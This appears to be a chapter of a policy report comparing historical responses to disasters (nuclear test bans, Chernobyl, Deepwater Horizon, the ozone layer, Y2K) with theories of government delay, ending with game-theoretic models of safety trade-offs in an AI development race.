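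Even so, the two sides came close in the spring of 1960. Negotiators agreed on a ban on all nuclear tests except small underground ones, which the powers would suspend for a time. The leaders were due to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension in Paris in May. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the dispute that followed broke up the summit before they could agree.

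Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, ended the nuclear testing moratorium on 1 September 1961 during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a 50-megaton Soviet bomb, the largest in history.

### What the Cuban Missile Crisis changed

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for several days both governments thought nuclear war was possible. Messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

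The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement after the Cuban missile crisis on 20 June 1963, setting up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. It was "no coincidence" that this came so soon after the crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had both promoted the idea before the crisis, but officials in both countries had objected, according to 27 East's *High-Stakes Hotline*. The United States had included "rapid and reliable communications" between leaders in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and the Soviet Union added a similar proposal to its own draft in July.

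Both offers had therefore been made three months before the crisis, but each was part of a plan for general disarmament that had little chance of success. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* notes that the Soviet measures could not be separated from the rest of Moscow's programme. In December 1962 the United States suggested adopting such measures one at a time, and six months later the two sides had a deal. The crisis seems to have persuaded both governments to take a useful small step without waiting for a large one. Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward", and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. A hotline removes no weapons and requires no inspections, so neither side risked much by agreeing first. A channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents would have the same advantage.

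The Cuban missile crisis made both leaders keener on a test ban treaty, but they still couldn't agree on inspections. At the end of 1962 Khrushchev said he might accept two or three a year, after a year of refusing any. The Americans had come down from 20 to between eight and ten, and Kennedy would have considered five or six. The gap was now small, but neither side closed it. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Stalin's government had feared the same thing in 1946, and the crisis had not made it any safer for Khrushchev to let inspectors in.

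The eventual agreement banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The United States had proposed a treaty of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. Secret letters between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June improved relations. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the text within weeks, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

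Accounts of the test ban treaty differ widely on how much the Cuban Missile Crisis mattered. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022) argues that the nuclear powers were not keen on a ban and that the crisis made one "possible, even necessary". Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* describes a window of opportunity in which a US arms control agency's existing proposals became the basis for the treaty. Williams and Viotti, in a history of arms control that the Nuclear Museum quotes, trace the treaty to fallout, calling it "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage from testing.

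Burr and Montford's documents suggest a further motive, fear of the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and he worried most about China. The Soviet Union worried about West Germany. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with Mao Zedong, and the American negotiator Averell Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the country that refused to cooperate. These concerns would have existed even without the crisis.

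The Cuban missile crisis probably explains the timing of the test ban treaty better than its contents. The two sides had almost agreed on a wider ban in 1960 without having recently come close to war, so a near miss was not strictly necessary. But by 1962 they were testing faster than ever, and without the crisis they might have taken years to return to the subject.

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it in Moscow, a large gain for public health, although France and China still tested in the atmosphere. It did much less to slow the arms race, because underground tests became routine. The public had been angry about fallout, so there was less pressure for a complete ban once the three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere.

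### Chernobyl and its conventions

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. Workers at a Swedish plant noticed unusual radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden demanded an explanation. Soviet authorities first evacuated about 116,000 people and resettled 210,000 more in later years, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that examines such cases for lessons about AI.

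On 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident deals with the Soviet silence. If an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger another country, the state where it happened must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the accident's time, place and nature, then supply further information that helps those countries protect their people. States may report accidents involving nuclear weapons but are not required to.

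Under the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, a state can ask for help. A state that receives a request must quickly decide and say whether it can help, but it has no duty to send anything. The IAEA passes on requests and coordinates offers.

Chatham House, a London think tank, cites the conventions as an example of a crisis producing agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked. It also credits the IAEA, which gave the two blocs a place to negotiate. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties. *The Option Space* argues that governments would have needed years without the agency. They could also start from the voluntary guidelines the IAEA had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting releases across borders in 1985. As with the *Exxon Valdez* and the drug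 laws, the disaster led governments to turn existing drafts into law.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 frightened people in many countries and changed American regulation, but it produced no treaty. Very little radiation escaped, and the United States could fix the faults at home. Chernobyl's fallout, by contrast, reached much of Europe and exposed a problem that no country could solve alone, because a government cannot make its neighbours warn it. The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the first international response was a non-binding action plan.

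The 1986 conventions cover what happens after an accident, and neither requires a government to run its reactors safely. States regarded safety as their own business, and a binding standard could have exposed their plants to foreign criticism or forced them to make expensive repairs. This changed after communist rule collapsed in eastern Europe. Western engineers could then study the Soviet-designed reactors there, many of which worried them. An IAEA conference in 1991 supported a convention on safety, experts began drafting it the next year, and governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994.

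The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety applies only to civil nuclear power plants on land. Each member state must have an independent regulator, check the safety of its plants and write regular reports for the other members to review at joint meetings. The convention has no international inspectors or penalties. Countries agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, but even mild rules on how a country runs its own plants took eight years and a political revolution. In an agreement on AI, countries would likewise accept a duty to report accidents more readily than limits on the work that might cause them.

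### Two treaties without a disaster

Rivals have also negotiated treaties without a major disaster happening first. The Option Space counts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as one example. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on the Moon, and military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The nearest thing to a warning was an American nuclear test high above the Pacific in July 1962, which damaged several satellites but killed nobody.

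The Outer Space Treaty was easy to accept because it required little of either side. Neither superpower had put nuclear weapons in orbit, and both had ground-based missiles that were more accurate and easier to control. They could track each other's satellites but could not see inside them, and the treaty gives states no right to inspect satellites, although it lets them visit each other's stations on the Moon. The Soviet Union also tested a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, and the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that this did not break the treaty. A weapon is easier to give up before anyone has built forces around it, and both sides kept to the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

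The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. President Nixon had already renounced such weapons in 1969. His advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that they could give poorer states a cheap way to kill on a large scale. No biological disaster had forced the decision, though an accident with nerve gas, a chemical weapon, had embarrassed the US army in 1968, when thousands of sheep died near its test site in Utah.

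The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. American leaders had given up a weapon they did not much want, so the Soviet violation hurt them less than it might have.

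In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The accident might have led governments to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the secrecy that made cheating possible also hid the evidence. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, outside scientists could not investigate freely, and the dispute lasted until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

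### Parity, checking and shared fear

The rivals lacked parity, or rough equality, in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal nuclear and conventional forces might have made a balanced bargain easier to find. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a test ban in 1963 even though the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons. By then each country could do terrible damage to the other, and the ban didn't require either to give up a weapon it already had. Parity matters more when an agreement limits the weapons themselves, because the side ahead must give up its lead or the side behind must agree to stay behind permanently.

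What the superpowers could agree to depended partly on whether they could check each other's compliance. They left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty because they could not agree on how to inspect for them. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that rivals will sometimes sign without any means of checking, and that such a promise may mean little. Checking is difficult when the inspector might learn something useful for an attack. The test ban avoided this problem because instruments outside a country could detect an atmospheric explosion without revealing where its missiles were. It is unclear whether anyone can find a similar signal for AI.

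The rivals shared a fear in nearly every case, including the failure of 1946, so shared fear was not enough to produce an agreement. It helped most when both governments feared the same thing and could reduce the danger without trusting each other much. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both feared an accidental war, fallout and new nuclear powers. In 1946 each feared the other having the bomb more than it feared the bomb in general, and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made both want the weapon more.

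The nuclear record may make cooperation on AI look easier than it is. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states can observe each other's nuclear tests and missile deployments, and that people could easily understand what a bomb would do, whereas the risk of an AI accident can seem theoretical or fantastic. They also argue that additional nuclear weapons add less value once a country can survive an attack and strike back, so a rival could decide it had enough. They see no such level yet for AI, where each improvement may bring a further advantage.

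## Why governments wait, and whether they always do

Governments often put off acting on dangers that their own experts have described, as British officials did with lifeboats and Congress did with oil tankers. Five explanations of this delay, published between 1972 and 1998, still shape research on it, and they differ on what a disaster changes.

### Public attention and the cost of changing course

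The economist Anthony Downs thought that public alarm has little to do with how bad a problem is. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which also expects a quick solution.
3. People learn that a solution would cost a great deal, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
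4. They get discouraged or bored, or avoid thinking about it, and a newer issue takes over.
5. Interest returns only now and then, but the agencies and programmes created earlier usually survive.

Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, stem from something that benefits the majority or a powerful group, and make dull news. If he was right, reformers have only a short time before people realize what solving the problem would require of them, and should use it to build institutions that will last.

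Downs relied on his impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished one of its organisations. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. Polls on the environment, Downs's own example, also suggest that attention fades but not to its old level. The subject dropped off the public's list of biggest problems, but support for environmental protection was not "a mere flash in the pan", according to *Environment an Enduring Concern* in *Resources*.

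David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, jobs, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the 1900s that saw dust from untarred roads as the motor car's most serious problem.

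Collingridge's dilemma implies that governments will act late even when voters are attentive and politicians are honest. He did not expect better forecasting to help much, and advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct easily. A disaster supplies the missing information but does not make the technology easier to change. The lifeboat case fits this account badly, because officials had done the arithmetic 26 years before the *Titanic* sank.

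### Windows, monopolies and focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon used 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s to explain why governments take up an idea when they do. He described three mostly independent "streams". Officials notice problems through statistics, complaints or accidents. Specialists work on proposals, often for years and sometimes with no particular problem in mind. Politics changes with elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change makes officials receptive, and a law can pass if somebody attaches a ready proposal to the problem before the window closes.

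On Kingdon's account, an accident achieves little if nobody has a proposal ready, and an election can create an opportunity for new policy without any accident. The law that passes after an accident may also not closely fit it, because the bill was written for another purpose. Senator Kefauver's drug bill, for example, grew out of an inquiry into prices but passed because of thalidomide.

Officials can also learn of a problem through routine inspections. Taylor, DeLeo and Birkland (2022) examine this in the case of the mid-Michigan dam failures. Federal regulators revoked one dam's licence in 2018 because its owner had not enlarged the spillway, and the dam collapsed in May 2020. The regulators knew about the problem, but that was not enough to get the dam repaired.

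In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policies stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. They argued that a small circle of officials, companies and legislators usually controls a policy area, and that a favourable public image of the policy helps them keep control by giving outsiders no reason to interfere. They called this a policy monopoly. Critics break it by changing the image and by taking the dispute somewhere new, such as a court or another congressional committee. Each new participant attracts others, so change speeds up once it starts.

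Their best-known example is American nuclear power. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, press coverage turned critical and opponents found new venues for challenging the industry. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which hurt an industry that was already losing its protection. Large changes can therefore begin without a disaster, and one that happens while the monopoly is intact may change little.

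Thomas Birkland studied disasters specifically in *After Disaster* (1997) and in an article the next year. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, and that does harm, or suggests greater harm to come, concentrated in one place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at about the same time, which leaves officials no chance to manage the news. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk doesn't meet that last condition because the Soviet government hid it.

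Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and used each one to argue for better preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress talked mostly about relief. After Three Mile Island, supporters and opponents of nuclear power both claimed to be right, since the reactor had failed but very little radiation had escaped. Birkland's work suggests that equally harmful events will affect policy differently, depending on whether an organised group is ready to use them and whether their meaning is clear.

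### What voters reward

Elections give officials another reason to wait, even when they believe the warnings. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured this for natural disasters in the United States. They combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in almost all of the country's 3,141 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who have lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. In an average year between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused $16.5 billion in damage, and the government spent $3.05 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

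Their statistical model compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings between elections. It also allowed for disaster damage and the governing party's previous vote in the county.

When disaster relief spending in a county rose from 1 dollar per person to 10, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every 27,000 dollars. The estimated effect of spending on preparedness was close to zero, even for projects that a president started and finished within one term.

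Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters reward relief but not preparedness. Voters did not reward spending in the final year before an election more than earlier spending, and they did not respond to very large preparedness projects either. Relief won votes when it was paid to individuals, but relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them.

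Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness from how damage in a county changed with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1 per cent increase in spending reduced damage by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged 47 billion dollars per cycle, so spending an extra 1 per cent, or 6.7 million dollars, saved about 49.4 million. That is 7.37 dollars saved per dollar spent within a single cycle. The projects also prevent damage in later cycles. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4 per cent annual interest and 6 per cent annual wear, which make each cycle's saving worth about two-thirds of the one before and bring the total saving to about 15 dollars per dollar spent.

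These estimates are rough. The study's margin of error implies that a dollar saved between $1.60 and $13 in one cycle, though even the low estimate is more than the dollar spent. Officials may also have funded the most useful projects first, in which case an extra dollar would save less than the average one.

A catastrophe can make voters care about preparedness for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent called flood protection their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, which exaggerates the fall, but Downs would have expected a decline. After Hurricane Betsy, forty years before Katrina, the government had started to improve the city's flood defences and planned to finish in 1978, but the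 work was still incomplete when Katrina struck.

Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that in elections from 1970 to 2006, voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage but responded far more to what those officials did about it. Americans also accepted heavy spending to prevent further attacks on airliners after September 2001. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport security is unusual because everybody can see it. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so Healy and Malhotra's explanation cannot account for any delay by China in reaching an agreement with the United States.

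### Testing the claim

Lists of laws that followed disasters are easy to make. Balleisen's *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014) begins one with mining accidents, railway accidents and cholera in the nineteenth century. But the five cases from 1912 to 1990 were chosen because they ended in a law. This is selection on the outcome, which leaves out disasters that led to no law. Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock's *Regulatory Crisis* (2017) has a similar limit. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2018), its cases are five British disasters that became crises for regulators.

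A fair test needs all four combinations of disaster or none and new rule or none.

| | Major new rule or programme | No major new rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Disaster first** | The five cases from 1912 to 1990; the Chernobyl conventions of 1986 | *Amoco Cadiz* oil spill, 1978 (no comprehensive US law); Deepwater Horizon, 2010 (no major US statute on drilling safety) |
| **No disaster first** | US rules on gene splicing, 1976; Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987; US acid rain programme, 1990; repairs for the Y2K computer bug, late 1990s | Most dangers most of the time, such as the lifeboat shortage before 1912 |

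Any genuine case in the lower left cell refutes the claim that governments act only after a disaster. Testing the weaker claim, that disasters make action more likely, requires comparing how often new rules appear in each row, and nobody has a complete count. The lower right cell is the hardest to fill because it includes supposed dangers that governments were right to ignore. Successful early action is also poorly recorded, because it prevents the disaster that historians would have written about.

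In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) studied the aftermath of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In their closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, they say they chose cases in which some change usually followed, to find out how it happened. They name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps led to no significant new regulation. Katrina is a doubtful example, because in 2006 Congress reorganised the federal disaster agency and provided 3.6 billion dollars for flood control. They cite the acid rain programme, which cut pollution from power stations, as an example of a rule made without a crisis.

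Voting records in Congress also count against a simple link between disasters and laws. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) examined five disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez*. According to *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a news report on the study, Kahn compared representatives' votes on 15 bills proposed soon after the disasters with their votes on 380 environmental measures from 1973 to 2002. On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills that followed the disasters. Those bills may have been more demanding than usual, in which case the disasters changed what Congress voted on without making its members more willing to regulate.

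### Deepwater Horizon and hurried reform

On 20 April 2010 an oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over three months, according to the *Introduction* to a book by Balleisen and colleagues. The spill was about 19 times as large as the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

Congress passed no comparable law. The House approved a bill on offshore drilling in July 2010 by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2012 Congress directed most of the civil fines from the spill to the Gulf coast, which helped repair the damage but did not make drilling safer.

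The executive branch acted without Congress. It suspended deepwater drilling for several months, issued new safety rules and broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both inspected rigs and collected the government's oil revenue. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) described the agency as "reorganized and rebranded" by October. So Deepwater Horizon counts as a disaster that led to no new rule only if "rule" means a statute. However, a later government can undo an agency's rules more easily than a statute. The Obama administration tightened the well-control rules in 2016, and the Trump administration loosened some of them in 2019.

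Congress may have done less than in 1990 for several reasons. The law passed after the *Exxon Valdez* already made polluters pay, and BP, the oil company responsible for the well, promised 20 billion dollars for claims. The parties had also moved apart since 1989, when the House passed its oil spill bill almost unanimously.

Breaking up an agency may not make the next accident less likely. The legal scholar Coglianese points out that a new structure helps only if the old structure caused the problem. Sometimes poor leadership is to blame, and sometimes nobody is, because some risk remains unless the activity is banned.

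Carrigan and Coglianese expanded on this in the first chapter of *Regulatory Breakdown* (2012). They argue that politicians tend to blame regulation first, then act on incomplete facts. Legislators use the disaster to revive pet projects, or interpret it to fit their ideology. The resulting rules can contribute to later disasters, according to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*.

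The campaign for lifeboats after the *Titanic* may have had such an effect. In July 1915 the excursion ship *Eastland* rolled over at its dock in Chicago and killed more than 800 people. The ship had been unstable for years, and the historian George Hilton blamed the disaster on the weight of the lifeboats and rafts its owners had just added to the upper decks.

Carrigan and Coglianese want Congress to study the evidence before it changes the rules. But if Downs and Kingdon are right, the chance to act may pass before the study is finished. Balleisen and colleagues found that some responses to crises were cosmetic, while others changed standards and incentives. They propose permanent expert agencies to investigate crises. Such an agency can start work at once. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*, the law professor Roberta Romano recommends expiry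 dates for laws passed in a crisis, which would force legislators to review them in a calmer period.

### Gene splicing, the ozone layer and Y2K

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. The work had hurt nobody, but some of them feared that a bacterium carrying cancer genes could escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they could discuss the risks. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk.

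In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of American medical research, made similar precautions compulsory for the laboratories it funded. It began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. Congress considered bills to cover private companies too, but passed none. The precautions also did not restrain secret military work. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was building up Biopreparat, its hidden biological weapons programme.

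The danger to the ozone layer was larger, and averting it required many states to agree. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so its loss would cause more skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

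When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the ozone hole was a striking warning, but it had caused no known deaths, and scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were responsible. The United States had an unusually clear interest in signing. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991, after richer countries agreed to a fund to help with the costs.

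Y2K was a software fault with a deadline. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, which meant many computers would read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. In 1998, Congress passed a law encouraging companies to share what they knew about faults. Around the new year, Russian and American officers in Colorado watched together for missile launches so that neither country would mistake a computer error for an attack.

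Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about why. Some countries that had spent much less on repairs, such as Italy, also had few problems. They may have depended less on old software, or benefited from repairs suppliers had made for other customers. This uncertainty may also help explain why preparedness wins few votes, since nobody can see the damage it prevented.

### When governments have acted early

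Officials in these cases had reason to take the risk seriously before many people were hurt. Y2K had a known date and a fault that any programmer could demonstrate. Measurements from Antarctica showed the loss of ozone. Gene splicing had no similar evidence, but the scientists who raised the alarm were doing the experiments themselves, so they were hard to dismiss as ignorant or hostile.

Acting also required little sacrifice compared with the feared harm, and governments had some ways to make others comply. Biologists lost some months of work on a limited set of experiments, and the National Institutes of Health could withhold money from laboratories that broke its rules. The ozone negotiators could use trade restrictions. Repairing computers cost far more, but each company or ministry that paid for repairs protected its own operations.

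A danger with no precedent is less likely to meet these conditions. Wiener (2016) argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, while the public worries more about dangers it has experienced. He thinks the best reason to act early on such risks is that people cannot learn about them from experience. Ordinary planning often neglects extremes. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, investigators found that engineers had designed the New Orleans levees for "standard" hurricanes (Bennear, 2017, *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*).

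Early action also did not require a government to give up an important advantage over a rival. Repairing American computers made the United States safer whatever Russia did, and a country that stopped using CFCs did not become weaker than one that continued. In game theory terms, S, the payoff for holding back alone, was high. The Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention did not require Washington to give up weapons it much wanted, whereas the Baruch Plan would have.

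## The first models of an AI race, 2013 to 2023

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side either races or pauses. AI developers can also race with more or less care, because testing and other precautions take time and money that could go into getting ahead. The first mathematical models of an AI race are about how much safety a developer gives up when a rival is close behind.

### Racing to the Precipice

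Most later models build on one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*. They wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
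3. A team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

The number e is the enmity between the teams. At 0 they do not care who wins, and at 1 they consider losing as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with shortcuts. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is decisive if capabilities can differ by at most 0.1 but rarely matters if they can differ by 10.

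### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the laggard has 0.6, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.2, and the laggard can beat it with any safety level below 0.4. Winning with a safety level just below 0.4 is worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth 0.7 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.28. The laggard therefore chooses the lower safety level and wins, which leaves the leader with about 0.16.

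The leader does better with a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.4. To win, the laggard would have to set its own safety level below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. The leader wins, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

The same reasoning works for any lead. Call the lead Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the laggard must go below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking does not pay as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. It implies these chances of disaster:

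| Leader's lead | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

In this version of the model, the laggard never builds anything, but the leader is careless because the laggard might. The formula can't be applied directly to a lead of a few months, like the American one at the end of 2026, because nobody knows how many months of work full precautions would require.

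### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

If teams know nothing, they all choose the same safety level s, and each of n teams wins one time in n. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway, it also raises the chance of disaster by ε. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

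If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones.

The paper's formulas give the following average chances of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
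| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, because no team knows that it is weak enough to need shortcuts. The last two columns differ because of which teams cut corners. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless team is a weak one, and it can win only if all the others are weaker still, which becomes rare as µ grows. When teams know everybody's capability, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the second team is close, and close contests remain fairly common. At low enmity and low µ, as in the first row, knowing everybody's capability is the safer of the two, because a leader who can see that it is well ahead cuts fewer corners.

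In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Public tests now let everyone compare released models, which moves the race closer to the last column, although companies can still keep unreleased ones secret.

Adding teams increases the danger when teams know either no one's capability or everyone's. When each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, for example, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and reducing enmity by building trust and sharing technology.

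### The assumption about losing

Later writers objected most to how the model values defeat. At full enmity, losing the race is as bad as a disaster, so a competitor that is behind has nothing to lose by taking risks. Roussel and colleagues depart from Armstrong by letting the harm from losing control exceed the value of winning.

However, the formula can already represent that view with a low value of e. Enmity, e, is how much worse losing is than winning, divided by how much worse disaster is than winning. For a government that considers disaster ten times as bad as losing, e is 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for full safety. The objection therefore applies mainly to the values that Armstrong and colleagues chose for their graphs, 0.5 and 1.

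Other simplifications are harder to remove. In the model, no player can decline to build, the highest score always wins, and everything happens at once. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) adds that the model leaves out the incentives behind the players' investment decisions.

### Luck and secrecy

In real research the stronger team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck to the two-state case of Armstrong's model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 99 per cent of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety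 level becomes Δ/e, as in Armstrong's model.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small shortcut then greatly improves the odds of winning. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness helps. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. If luck matters a great deal, two evenly matched states that can see each other gain little by cutting corners, so both become more careful. A weak state that cannot see its rival has less reason to change its behaviour.

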